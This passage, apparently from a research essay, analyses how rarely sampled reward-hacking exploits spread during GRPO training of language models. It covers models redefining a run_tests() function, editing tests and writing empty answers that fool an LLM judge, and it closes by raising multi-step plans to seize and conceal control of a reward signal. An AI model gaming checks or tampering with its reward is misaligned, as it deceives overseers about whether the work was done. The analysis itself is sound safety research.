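*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) and *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) both derive these formulas. The table's last column, √(q(1−q)), measures how strongly the whole group pushes the policy. It multiplies the difference between the average gradient of the successes and the average gradient of the failures.

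| Successes in a group of 16 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure | Push from the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 0.58 | −1.73 | 0.43 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 | 0.24 |
| 16 | 0 | – | 0 |

A group's only success gets the largest advantage of any success in the table, but a group with eight successes pushes the policy about twice as hard overall.

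When every rollout earns the same reward, as on a task that the policy already solves every time, an exploit gets no advantage. Implementations typically skip such prompts, according to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026). If the policy solves the task in fourteen of sixteen rollouts, fails in one and edits the tests in one, the edit gets an advantage of 0.26, the same as each real solution.

Lyu and colleagues saw this difference in their mathematics experiments, where exploits became established only on hard problems. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of answers to hard problems and 61% to 67% of answers to easy ones. With eight rollouts per group, an accepted exploit therefore had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems and only 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones.

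There is an exception when the reward has a second component. *EFRame* (2025) points out that if all the answers in a group are equally right or wrong, a bonus, such as one for brevity, determines the advantages by itself. Editing a test usually takes fewer tokens than repairing a function, so a brevity bonus could make the edit more likely even when every rollout passes.

### Why a trajectory that never recurs can still matter

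Rewarding a hit also changes the probability of other trajectories, because they depend on the same weights. If the model edits the test file after reading that the tests still fail, and this is rewarded, the update makes that choice more likely in contexts that the model represents in a similar way, even if the wording differs. Raising the probability of only the hit's exact text would be pointless, since that text will almost certainly never appear again.

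Suppose the update reinforces trajectory y on prompt x, with advantage A and learning rate η. For a small step, the change in the log-probability of another trajectory y′, on the same prompt or a different one, is approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi(y' \mid x') \approx \eta A \;\nabla \log \pi(y' \mid x') \cdot \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

where π is the policy and ∇ is the gradient with respect to its weights. If the two gradients point in similar directions, reinforcing y also raises y′. If they point in opposite directions, it lowers y′.

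Schaul, Borsa and colleagues calculated this effect in *Ray Interference* (2019) for a tiny policy with two situations and two actions. The situations shared only one of three parameters, and each rewarded a different action. The cosine between their gradients was −0.5, so learning in one situation set back learning in the other. If both had rewarded the same action, the same calculation would give +0.5, so learning in one would help the other. This may favor exploits, because the same edit can work on many coding tasks while each honest repair is different.

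In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) provide some evidence of transfer between prompts in large models. They trained a model to write formal proofs, with one pass through 9,600 theorems and 32 attempts at each. The model solved 7,860 theorems during training, while an unchanged model solved 7,707. Each theorem was new to the model when it came up, so apart from sampling noise, the improvement came from training on other theorems. Deng and colleagues' simulator of reward hacking also lets outcomes on one prompt change behavior on others.

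However, a single hit also reinforces reasoning that had nothing to do with the edit, because every token in the hit gets the same advantage. Over many hits, the effect on irrelevant wording tends to cancel out because that wording is about as common among the misses, while every hit contains the edit.

### Two laws of growth

The simplest model of how an exploit's probability grows has two behaviors, the exploit, which always earns a reward of 1, and everything else, which earns 0. The exploit's probability is p = 1/(1+e^(−z)), where z is its log-odds. Training changes z, and p changes with z at the rate p(1−p).

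The plain policy gradient, without GRPO's normalization, moves z in proportion to the slope of the expected reward. The expected reward is p, so z rises at the rate ηp(1−p), and

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p(1-p)\cdot \eta\,p(1-p) = \eta\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

When p is small, this is about ηp². One factor of p appears because a given change in z multiplies the odds, which adds little to a small probability. The other appears because the policy must sample the exploit before training can reward it. Schaul and colleagues derived the same law up to a constant. They also showed that supervised training lacks the second factor, because its examples come from outside the policy.

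The alternative is *replicator dynamics*, a model from evolutionary game theory in which each behavior grows in proportion to its own frequency and to how far its reward exceeds the average. The exploit earns 1 and the average is p, so

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,p(1-p)$$

Takeover in this model means that p reaches 50%. Integrating each law from a starting rate p₀ gives

$$\eta t_{\text{plain}} = \frac{1}{p_0}-\frac{1}{1-p_0}+2\ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}, \qquad \eta t_{\text{replicator}} = \ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}$$

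The first of these times grows as 1/p₀ and the second only as log(1/p₀). The table also includes GRPO. The unit of time differs between methods, so the useful comparison is between the two starting rates within a row.

| Method | Growth when p is small | Time from p₀ = 10^-3 | Time from p₀ = 10^-6 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | p² | 1,013 | 1,000,027 | 987 |
| GRPO, groups of 16 | 3.87p² | about 270 | about 258,000 | about 960 |
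| GRPO, unlimited group size | p^1.5 | 63 | 2,000 | 32 |
| Replicator dynamics | p | 6.9 | 13.8 | 2 |

A behavior a thousand times rarer takes about a thousand times as long to take over under the plain law, but twice as long under replicator dynamics. Under both, an exploit with p = 0 stays at 0. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, describe this as a barrier that training with a verifier cannot cross.

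The two laws are closely related. According to *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026), ordinary gradient ascent multiplies each behavior's change by that behavior's current probability. Natural gradient ascent, which measures a step's size by how much it changes the policy's probabilities, removes this factor and gives the replicator equation. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) turns that equation into a training method for neural networks.

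### Where real training falls between them

GRPO's normalization moves growth toward the replicator law, but only in large groups. Davis and Recht (2025) showed in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that with unlimited samples, GRPO performs gradient ascent on 2 arcsin√p instead of p. The slope of 2 arcsin√p is 1/√(p(1−p)), which changes the plain law to p^1.5(1−p)^1.5, the third row of the table. Dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation would give replicator growth. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly places GRPO between plain reinforcement learning and maximum likelihood. Plain reinforcement learning gives rare successes no boost, GRPO boosts them by about 1/√p, and maximum likelihood boosts them by 1/p.

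At p = 10^-6, a boost of 1/√p would be a factor of 1,000. A group of sixteen rollouts can't produce a boost that large, because a success always makes up at least one sixteenth of its own group. Davis and Recht's formula for finite groups implies that the boost for a group of G rollouts approaches √(G−1) as p falls, which is 3.87 for sixteen rollouts. GRPO therefore follows the plain law with a larger constant when p is far below 1/G.

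Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026), in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derived the replicator law differently, by assuming unlimited samples and that each step finds the best policy subject to a penalty for moving away from the previous one. They pointed out that when success is rare, most of the work is in sampling. Each useful update takes about 1/(Mp) groups of M rollouts. Slowing the replicator law by a factor of 1/p to account for this raises the times in the table from 6.9 and 13.8 to about 1,005 and 1,000,012. The number of useful updates therefore follows the logarithmic law, but the number of rollouts still grows as 1/p.

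A simple calculation shows both patterns. Suppose every rewarded hit raises p by 20%, a factor He and colleagues used in a rough estimate of GRPO's effect. Going from 10^-3 to 50% then takes about 35 hits, and going from 10^-6 takes about 72. The average wait for a hit is 1/p rollouts and shortens by a sixth after each hit, so from a starting probability p₀ the waits add up to about 6/p₀ rollouts. At 256 rollouts per step, the first behavior reaches 50% after about 6,000 rollouts, or 23 steps, and the second after about 6 million, or 23,000 steps. The 20% is probably too high. Lyu and colleagues counted 234 to 804 rewarded responses before an exploit took hold, although many of their patterns started at rates of a percent or more.

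One can try to get replicator growth from samples by dividing each hit's effect by its probability, so that a one-in-a-million hit counts a million times as much. Morrill, Bowling and colleagues (2022) found in *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* that this correction cancels out in the ordinary policy gradient but remains in the replicator version, whose updates therefore vary more. The first hit would still take about a million rollouts, but the policy might then change abruptly.

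The optimizer also matters. Adam, which is widely used, divides each weight's recent average gradient by the square root of its recent average squared gradient, which largely cancels the gradient's size. If a weight received a steady signal from the exploit and nothing else, z would rise at a constant rate and growth would be logarithmic. That requires hits in nearly every step, and when hits are thousands of steps apart, Adam may enlarge the effect of each but can't make them more frequent. Most weights also receive gradients from ordinary tasks, and if these are much larger, Adam scales the exploit's contribution down along with them.

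### Competition from honest rewards

The two-behavior model is favorable to the exploit, because everything else earns zero. Suppose instead that the exploit earns the reward with probability a, and an ordinary attempt earns it with probability b. Under the plain policy gradient, the growth rate is then multiplied by a−b. In GRPO with large groups, it becomes approximately

$$\frac{dp}{dt} \approx \eta\,\frac{a-b}{\sqrt{b(1-b)}}\,p^2$$

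when p is small. If ordinary attempts sometimes succeed, the rewards vary even without the exploit, so dividing by their standard deviation no longer boosts rare hits by 1/√p. Rad and colleagues found the same return to p² in a model in which a faulty checker sometimes rejects correct answers.

With a = 0.9, the fraction is 1.75 when ordinary attempts succeed 20% of the time (b = 0.2), 0.61 when b = 0.6, and zero when b = 0.9. If b is above 0.9, the exploit becomes less likely. Successful training on the real task can therefore stop the policy from adopting an exploit, provided that it raises b before the exploit becomes common.

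Rad and colleagues also found that the sign of the gap determined the outcome when they trained a small model to write Python programs with randomly corrupted rewards. Accuracy rose when the checker accepted correct programs more often than incorrect ones, and fell when it accepted incorrect programs more often. In their theoretical model, the size of the gap affects only how fast accuracy changes. Unlike random corruption, a real exploit can appear on only some prompts, and its success rate can change as training refines it.

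If two behaviors earn the same reward, the more common one has an advantage. Suppose 20% of rollouts repair the function, 0.1% edit the tests, and both always earn 1. The plain policy gradient raises the score of each behavior in proportion to its probability, so the score for repairing rises 200 times as fast. In Rad and colleagues' analysis of GRPO, the correct solution that starts as the most probable eventually displaces the others. Under replicator dynamics, however, repairs would stay 200 times as common as test edits.

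He and colleagues found a related bias in practice. For the first 800 theorems, they sorted each group's proofs by their probability under the starting model and checked which correct proofs had become more probable by the end of training. GRPO usually raised the probability of correct proofs that were already likely and almost never raised that of the least likely ones. The trained model did better than the starting model with up to 16 attempts per theorem but worse with several hundred. *CoRPO* (2025) cites this "rank bias" as a cause of a policy's outputs becoming less varied.

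This gives some support to the argument from limited exploration, but less than it seems to. He and colleagues measured the probability of exact proofs, and a class of behaviors can become more common while one exact example becomes rarer. They also ranked the correct proofs within a group, so their comparison is most relevant when an exploit appears in the same group as honest successes, and less relevant when it is the only success. They suspected that the optimizer caused the bias, since GRPO's objective does not itself favor probable solutions.

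Methods that counter the bias could also help exploits. In one study, He and colleagues reduced the reward for the most probable correct proofs by up to 25%. Combined with a stronger drift penalty, this raised the number of theorems solved during training from 7,860 to 8,023. Reducing the reward this way would help a rare exploit that shares a group with honest repairs. It would not change the advantage of a lone success, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels any rescaling of a single reward. One of Heckel and colleagues' weightings does change it, giving a lone success among sixteen an advantage of 15 instead of 3.87. On an arithmetic task, that weighting raised final accuracy from about 74% to 80%. Neither method distinguishes a rare correct solution from a rare exploit that earns the same reward.

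### The drift penalty and clipping

Two other parts of GRPO restrict how much the policy can change. The algorithm maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here ρ is the probability of a token under the policy being updated divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. The clip function replaces any ρ outside the range from 1−ε to 1+ε with the nearer endpoint. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from a reference copy, usually the starting model, and β sets the strength of the KL penalty.

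The drift penalty limits how far the policy moves in total. If training continued until reward and penalty balanced, the exploit's odds would be

$$\text{final odds} = \text{starting odds} \times e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

where Δ is the difference in reward between the exploit and everything else. With Δ = 1 and β = 0.1, the odds can rise by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. A behavior that starts at 10^-3 would end at 96%, but one that starts at 10^-6 would end at only 2.2%. A penalty of this strength could therefore stop the rarer exploit permanently.

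GRPO's normalization weakens this protection. In Mroueh's analysis, Δ is the difference between the normalized rewards, which is 1/√(p(1−p)) apart from a small constant. Δ is never much below 2, so at β = 0.1 the odds can rise by a factor of roughly e^20 (nearly 500 million) or more. An exploit with a one-in-a-million chance could then become more than 99% likely. He et al. initially used a weaker penalty, with β = 0.02, and Lyu et al. used none. If a developer periodically replaces the reference copy with the current policy, the limit is then measured from the new copy.

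Clipping limits the incentive to change a token's probability within one batch. With ε = 0.2 and a positive advantage, the token's gradient becomes zero once its probability has risen by more than 20%, because further increases don't improve the objective. This matters most for rare tokens. A token at 0.1% reaches the limit at 0.12%, whereas one at 60% can rise to 72%. Lyu and colleagues set the upper limit at a 28% increase.

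Many other changes remain possible:

- A single step can overshoot the limit. If the developer makes only one update per batch, ρ is 1 when the algorithm computes the gradient, so clipping never takes effect.
- The limit applies to each token, not to the whole trajectory. Raising ten tokens by 20% each makes their sequence about six times as probable.
- Shared weights can raise the probability of trajectories that the batch did not contain, and clipping doesn't apply to those.
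- Each new batch starts from the current policy. Thirty-eight increases of 20% multiply a small probability by about 1,000.

The DeepSeek run sampled new rollouts about 650 times, and the baseline for clipping moved each time. Clipping can slow the spread of an exploit over a few updates but doesn't limit it over a whole run.

He et al. found that clipping can help rare solutions. When they made several updates per batch, the more probable correct proofs reached the clipping limit first, and later updates then raised the probability of the others. Making two updates per batch, with a stronger drift penalty, raised the number of theorems solved from 7,860 to 8,008.

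### Gaps between hits and decay

With 256 rollouts per step, a behavior with a probability of 10^-3 appears about once every four steps, and one with a probability of 10^-6 about once every 3,900. Meanwhile, updates from other rollouts keep changing the policy. If an honest solution rises from 20% to 80% of rollouts and everything else shrinks in proportion, an exploit's probability falls from 10^-3 to 2.5 × 10^-4, even if no attempt at it has failed. An exploit that is sampled and earns no reward also loses probability, but only if another rollout in the group succeeds.

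When rewarded hits raise p and it otherwise decays, p may grow only if rewarded hits are frequent enough. Lyu and colleagues call the expected number of rewarded hits per step a pattern's *exposure*. Suppose each rewarded hit raises p by 20%, and p otherwise falls by 1% per step. Then ln p rises by 0.18 with each rewarded hit and falls by 0.01 per step, so p grows on average only if the pattern's exposure exceeds 0.01/0.18, or about 0.055. If every hit earns the reward, this corresponds to a base rate of about one in 4,700.

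A behavior that starts at 10^-3 is above the threshold and tends to grow. One that starts at 10^-6 would average only about 0.026 hits before fading away, even in a run of unlimited length. But the formula 1−(1−p)^N keeps p constant, so it makes a hit practically certain once N is large enough.

Prime Intellect's claim that there is "no safe rarity threshold" therefore fails in this model, but a developer couldn't rely on the model to set a threshold. Decay won't necessarily continue at 1% per step, and an unrewarded behavior can become more common, as "iron" did when Prime Intellect rewarded "Tuesday". The gain per hit also depends on the learning rate, the group size and the difficulty of the prompts.

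## Experiments on how rare exploits spread during training

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 measured how often a model produced an exploit before training and when the exploit took over. Different setups can be compared by their expected hits, calculated as the exploit's rate before training times the number of rollouts sampled before takeover. The actual number of hits is higher because the exploit becomes more common as training reinforces it. The exploit took over after about 20 expected hits in some experiments and after 200 to 300 in others. In one experiment, an exploit with about 2,800 expected rewards didn't spread.

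### Takeover after about 20 expected hits

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) describes an extended version of the coding experiment in which a model could replace the function that ran its tests. Qwen3-4B solves programming problems from LeetCode. According to the prompt, a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution. If the model's code defines its own run_tests() that checks nothing, it earns the same reward as a correct solution.

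The prompt doesn't mention this possibility, but it includes the function's name, which every version of the exploit needs. Without the name, the base rate would presumably be much lower.

In the first version of the experiment, from 2025, with its base rate of 0.09% and 256 rollouts per step, the model learned the exploit after about 80 to 100 steps, although the researchers gave no exact threshold for this. The expected hits at the starting rate were therefore between

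$$256 \times 0.0009 \times 80 \approx 18 \quad\text{and}\quad 256 \times 0.0009 \times 100 \approx 23$$

The first hit took only about four steps on average, so most of the time before takeover came after the exploit first appeared. The number of rewarded hits was lower than these figures because the 0.09% includes failed attempts.

For the extended version, Wong and colleagues trained for 400 steps and repeated every condition ten times. They counted a run as reward hacking once exploits outnumbered correct solutions, or once the share of correct solutions fell below half its starting value. With no monitor, all ten runs on the standard set of problems met one of these criteria. Some of the replacement functions returned immediately, some printed the results without checking them, and some checked only the easiest examples.

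Prime Intellect's experiment with hidden words gives similar figures for its rarest words. Each run rewarded a different word and lasted 100 steps, with 128 stories per step. The table adds the expected number of hits to the published results.

| Rewarded word | Base rate | Steps until half the stories contained it | Expected hits at the starting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 (47.7% at step 100) | more than 20 |
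| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 26 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 36 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 110 |

A sixth word, "whisper", was already in most stories before training. Prime Intellect writes that above a base rate of 1%, each doubling of the rate saves three to five steps, and that the relationship flattens below 1%. But its figures mostly show a steeper relationship at low rates. "Copper" was a little less than a quarter as common as "midnight" and took 27 steps longer. "Tuesday" was half as common as "copper" and took at least 55 steps longer.

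The claim that there is "no safe rarity threshold" is based on only three words with base rates below 1%. The rarest of them was still in just under half the stories when training stopped, and its base rate is very uncertain. A proper test would need much rarer words and longer runs. For a word with a base rate of one in 100,000, it would take 2 million rollouts, or about 15,600 steps of this size, to expect 20 that contain the word. Prime Intellect puts the cost of a run at $0.64, so the test would cost roughly $100.

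### Takeover after hundreds of rewards

Exploits needed much more reinforcement in Lyu and colleagues' mathematics experiments. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model and studied 14 kinds of empty answer that might fool the language model grading its responses, such as the words "Thought process:" or a bare claim that the answer is correct.

The model almost never wrote the empty patterns on its own, so the researchers fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers after replacing some with the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the shares rotated between three versions of the model. This let the researchers vary how often the model produced a pattern without changing how often the judge accepted it. They measured both rates before training and used them to calculate each pattern's exposure (rewarded hits per step).

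The 36 main runs each had 300 steps of 256 rollouts. A pattern counted as exploited when its share of wrong but accepted answers rose at least five percentage points above its starting level in two consecutive evaluations. In the 12 runs where this happened, the pattern exploited first always had the highest exposure, but it had the highest acceptance rate in only six and the highest base rate in two. In five of the 12, it ranked highest on neither rate, so a developer who measured just one of them would have missed it.

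The model had received between 234 and 804 rewards for a pattern before its exploitation began. The time until the first exploitation in a run was close to inversely proportional to exposure. With t as the number of steps and x as the exposure, the fitted relationship is

$$t \approx 281\,x^{-1.03}$$

For exposures between 2 and 10, t times x is about 260 to 280 expected rewards at the starting rate. Individual runs typically differed from the fitted time by a factor of about 1.5.

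Lyu and colleagues tested the relationship in six further runs with only two planted patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. They chose each pair so that one pattern had the higher exposure and the other had either the higher base rate or the higher acceptance rate. The pattern with the higher exposure won in all six runs. Exploitation began after 40 to 60 steps. At the starting rate, the expected number of rewards by then was 169 to 200, but the actual number was 378 to 670 because the patterns had become more common.

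No pattern in the main runs took over from an exposure below 1.92, which is a rewarded hit in 0.75% of rollouts. That rate is nearly 600 times the rate at which a run of 76,800 rollouts would be expected to contain one rewarded hit. But 1.92 isn't a general threshold. By the fitted relationship, a pattern with an exposure of 0.94 would take over at step 300, just as the runs ended, and even lower exposures might be enough in a longer run.

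Patterns with exposures below 1.92 before training also took over in three of the six further runs, after another exploit had spread. Their exposures were 0.89 to 1.46, but the judge accepted them more often than the first exploit. Once most answers in a group used the first exploit, answers that used a more reliable one still had a positive advantage.

Blocking an exploit didn't protect the model for long. Two runs repeated the training with a rule that rejected the previously dominant pattern. Another pattern became dominant only 10 steps later in one run and 20 in the other.

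The experiments have clear limits. They used one small model, and in the main runs the empty patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. The 12 runs with exploitation also started from only three versions of the model, so they are not fully independent.

### Exploits that appeared but did not spread

The run without planted patterns shows that a rare behavior can occur during training without being learned. Lyu and colleagues found 19 of the empty patterns in 174,760 answers from the original model. At that rate, a run of 76,800 rollouts would contain about eight, with a 99.98% chance of at least one. The run contained five, so the formula 1−(1−p)^N gave a good forecast of whether the patterns would occur, but none of the five spread.

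Their exposure was at most 0.03 expected rewards per step, even if the judge accepted every one. At that rate, accumulating the roughly 270 expected rewards that takeover required elsewhere would take nearly 10,000 steps, but the run had only 300 steps.

A high exposure didn't always make a pattern spread either. On easy problems, where an accepted exploit has little advantage, patterns with exposures of up to 9.4 stayed at their starting level for the whole run. At the highest exposure, the expected number of rewards over the run was about 2,800. The sets of hard and easy problems also came from different sources in different proportions, so difficulty may not be the only cause of the different results.

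Wong and colleagues found a weaker effect of the same kind in their coding experiment when they compared the standard problems with an easier set. Before training, the model solved 20% of the standard problems and 49% of the easier ones. Only six of the ten runs on the easier set became reward hackers, and exploits spread an average of 70 steps later than on the standard set. Extending the easier runs from 400 to 800 steps barely changed the rate of reward hacking. If the base rate was 0.09% on these problems too, the model would be expected to sample the exploit about 184 times in 800 steps, eight to ten times the number expected before the exploit took over in the first version. The runs that did not become reward hackers had therefore probably sampled the exploit many times.

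In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained eight models to combine a set of numbers with arithmetic operations so that the result equals a target. Each model can edit both the file with the problem and the file with the test, and it earns the reward if the test passes, whether or not the arithmetic is right. Only two of the models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, while the other six got better at the arithmetic instead.

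EleutherAI's attempts to produce reward hacking through reinforcement learning failed. This may be because no exploit appeared during training, or because exploits appeared but didn't spread. The first explanation would support the argument from limited exploration. Under the second, the model could still learn the exploit with a higher learning rate or harder problems. Counting the rewarded exploits in the training rollouts would show which explanation is right.

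### Raising the base rate before training

Khalifa and colleagues also showed that a small change before reinforcement learning can determine the outcome. They collected solutions to the number task from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. Filtering solutions this way is a common way to prepare training data, but o4-mini had occasionally cheated when it couldn't find a solution. About 1.2% of the solutions they kept, roughly 190, were exploits.

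The researchers fine-tuned models on these solutions and then trained them by reinforcement learning. The models still almost never cheated at the start of reinforcement learning, but most of those that had previously resisted the exploit learned it within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct eventually cheated in 96% of its answers. When the researchers removed the exploits from the fine-tuning data and repeated the reinforcement learning, its cheating rate stayed near zero. Llama 3.1 8B, however, didn't learn the exploit even after fine-tuning, and two smaller models cheated in fewer than 20% of answers.

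The share of exploits in the data seems to matter more than their number. Llama 3.2 3B, one of those smaller models, stayed below 20% after training on 15,599 examples that included about 190 exploits, but reached about 80% after training on 2,000 examples that included 100.

The fine-tuning data may also influence which exploit a model learns. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated almost entirely by making the test always pass. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned from reinforcement alone, changed the target number to match a sum it could compute. Khalifa and colleagues attribute the difference to fine-tuning, although the two models also differ in size.

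In its 2025 study of reward hacking in its own coding environments, Anthropic gave models knowledge of particular exploits before or during reinforcement learning. Wong and colleagues list the study among those that needed prompting, fine-tuning or other measures to prime a model for reward hacking. An exploit such as adding a settings file that rewrites the test report requires specific code, and an unprimed model may not produce a single rewarded example in a training run of practical length. Priming raises p, so researchers can study what happens once exploits spread, but they can't use the results to estimate how likely an unprimed model would have been to find the exploits.

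### Different outcomes from the same starting policy

The time to takeover depends on more than the base rate. Deng and colleagues repeated the run_tests() experiment with models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, and added another loophole in which a solution only had to pass the examples shown in the prompt. They defined takeover as the first step at which half the rollouts were exploits. Across 325 runs, some policies that started with a higher rate of exploits took longer to reach takeover than policies that started with a lower one. Even with the same starting policy, the timing depended on the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of rollouts.

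Chance also had a large effect on how long takeover took. When the researchers used the median of five runs to predict the median of five more with identical settings, the average error was 23.5%. Their simulator, fitted to ten runs of the smaller model, predicted the larger model's median with an error of 11.3%. A single run is therefore weak evidence about how long takeover usually takes, and Prime Intellect's table is based on single runs.

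The order of the problems affected when the exploit took over, because it changed what the exploit had to compete with. Putting the easiest problems first led to earlier takeover than many other orders did. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order concentrates the hard problems late in training, where correct solutions are rare. They used the simulator to choose four orders, which delayed takeover by an average of 97% compared with four ordinary orders of the same problems.

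They also found that more rollouts per prompt could bring takeover forward, which they attributed to a greater chance of discovering the exploit. But raising the number of rollouts per prompt from 16 to 64 also raised the number per step from 256 to 1,024, and the advantage of a lone success from about 3.9 to 7.9. At the same base rate, each step then contains four times as many hits on average, so takeover could come after fewer steps without coming after fewer rollouts.

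In the loophole with visible examples, programs that stored the expected answers came to dominate, although they were rare at first. Before training, they were much rarer than genuine but incorrect attempts, which were relatively common among solutions that passed only the examples. One plausible reason is that storing answers works the same way on every problem, so rewarding it on one problem encourages it on others more than rewarding a particular wrong program does.

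### Expected hits compared

The table leaves out two studies. Deng and colleagues show their starting rates only in graphs, and Khalifa and colleagues describe theirs as nearly zero. For the last two rows, the expected hits cover the whole run because no exploit took over.

| Experiment | Base rate | Steps to takeover | Expected hits at the starting rate | Threshold for takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
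| Replacing run_tests(), first version | 0.09% | 80–100 | 18–23 | not exact |
| Prime Intellect, "Tuesday" | 0.16% | more than 100 | more than 20 | 50% of stories |
| Prime Intellect, "copper" to "forgotten" | 0.31%–7.81% | 45–11 | 18–110 | 50% of stories |
| Lyu and colleagues, two planted patterns | 1.4%–2.6% | 40–60 | 204–327, of which 169–200 rewarded | rise of 5 points |
| Lyu and colleagues, main runs on hard problems | at least 0.75% rewarded | about 281/x^1.03 | about 260–280 rewarded | rise of 5 points |
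| Lyu and colleagues, no planted patterns | about 0.01% | none in 300 | 8 | rise of 5 points |
| Lyu and colleagues, easy problems | varied | none in 300 | up to 2,800 rewarded | rise of 5 points |

The difference between the studies is larger than it looks because they used different thresholds. Reaching a rise of five percentage points is much easier than reaching half of all rollouts, yet it took about ten times as many expected hits.

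### Why some exploits needed more hits than others

The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, is the most likely reason for the large gap. It was 7 × 10^(−5) in the run_tests() experiment and 10^(−4) in Prime Intellect's, but only 10^(−6) in the experiments of Lyu and colleagues. With smaller updates, the policy needs more hits to change by the same amount. These rates aren't directly comparable, though, because Wong and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. LoRA usually requires a higher learning rate than training the whole model.

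Deng and colleagues provide more direct evidence by changing the learning rate within one setup. The four-billion-parameter model usually reached takeover during training at a learning rate of 7 × 10^(−5), but at 3 × 10^(−5) most or all of the ten runs appear to have finished without it. This is an inference from their error figures. When a run never reaches takeover, they record its final step as the takeover time. At the lower learning rate, every prediction of the median takeover time was exactly right, which would be very unlikely if takeover had occurred at different steps.

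Problem difficulty explains differences within each study, but not the gap between the studies. About 20% of early rollouts earned the reward on both the standard coding problems and the hard mathematics problems, so a rewarded exploit had a similar advantage in both. The penalty for drifting from the starting model can't explain the gap either, because Lyu and colleagues didn't use one and their runs still needed more hits.

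The effect of difficulty also depends on how the exploit is rewarded. Prime Intellect tested this by secretly rewarding the word "silver" in short texts about exercise that also had to meet visible rules. The total reward was a weighted sum of the score for the visible rules and the hidden score for the word. The word appeared in half the texts after 38 steps when the visible rules were nearly impossible to satisfy, and after 47 steps when the model already satisfied them every time. In two intermediate versions, where the model could gradually improve its visible score, this took 58 and 77 steps.

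An easy task therefore helped the hidden word spread, whereas easy problems in the mathematics experiments stopped exploits from spreading, because the rewards worked differently. A text that satisfied the rules and contained "silver" scored higher than one that only satisfied the rules, so the word had an advantage even when every text was otherwise perfect. An empty answer that fooled the judge scored only as high as a correct one, and most exploits of a coding test also score no higher than a correct solution.

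### Which growth laws fit

The expected hits at the starting rate also help distinguish the growth laws. Under the plain policy gradient, takeover requires the same number of expected hits for every rare behavior. Under growth proportional to p^1.5, the number rises with the square root of the base rate, and under replicator dynamics it rises almost in proportion to the base rate.

Prime Intellect's runs are the best test of the three laws because they differ only in the rewarded word. The next table shows how many steps each law predicts when scaled to match the result for "copper". The predictions use the unrounded base rates for a sample of 640 stories.

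| Rewarded word | Observed steps | Plain law (p²) | Growth as p^1.5 | Replicator law (p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | more than 100 | 89 | 64 | 50 |
| Copper | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Ocean | 44 | 30 | 37 | 42 |
| Midnight | 18 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| Forgotten | 11 | 2 | 8 | 19 |

Growth as p^1.5 fits the two most common words best, while the plain law comes closest for "Tuesday". The theory for finite groups predicts this shift toward the plain law at low base rates. However, the results can't establish the shift, because there were only a few runs and the lowest rate is based on just one or two stories. If the true rate of "Tuesday" was half the measured rate, the plain law would predict about 180 steps.

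The results of Lyu and colleagues also favor the slower laws. If exploits start at rates between 1% and 4% and have to rise by five percentage points, the time to takeover should be roughly proportional to the base rate raised to a power of −1.2 under the plain law, −0.9 under p^1.5 and −0.5 under replicator dynamics. The measured power was −1.03. The comparison is only approximate because the exposures also differed in how often the judge accepted each pattern.

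The remaining studies don't show which of the three laws is correct. The run_tests() experiment has only one stated base rate. Khalifa and colleagues found that more exploits in the fine-tuning data led to earlier cheating, but all three laws predict this. Llama 3.2 3B's final cheating rate was about the same whatever the share of exploits. Qwen2.5-3B's rate leveled off at about 19% when exploits made up 5% of its data, and at roughly half when they made up 10% or 20%. The two-behavior model behind the laws predicts instead that the exploit eventually takes over.

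The choice of law matters most for exploits much rarer than any in these tests. The lowest stated base rate from which an exploit took over is 0.09%, after about 20,000 to 26,000 rollouts. For a behavior with a base rate of one in a million, under otherwise identical conditions, the plain law predicts takeover after 18 to 23 million rollouts. Growth as p^1.5 predicts takeover after only 600,000 to 800,000, but the expected number of hits in that many rollouts is less than one, so the faster law can't hold at base rates that low.

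## Strategies that need several unlikely steps

Each exploit in these experiments took only a replacement function, a single word or an empty phrase. The argument from limited exploration also covers more elaborate strategies, such as seizing control of the reward signal. To do that, a model might have to find the program that computes its reward, gain permission to change it, make a change that works and hide the evidence, all in one rollout. If each step is unlikely, the full sequence can be far too rare to sample. But the steps may be unlikely only because the model seldom sets out to do any of them. In that case, the full sequence is much more likely than the product of the separate rates.

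### Multiplying the steps

Suppose a plan has m steps, the model completes each one with probability q, and completing one step makes the others neither more nor less likely. The base rate of the whole plan is then

$$p = q^m$$

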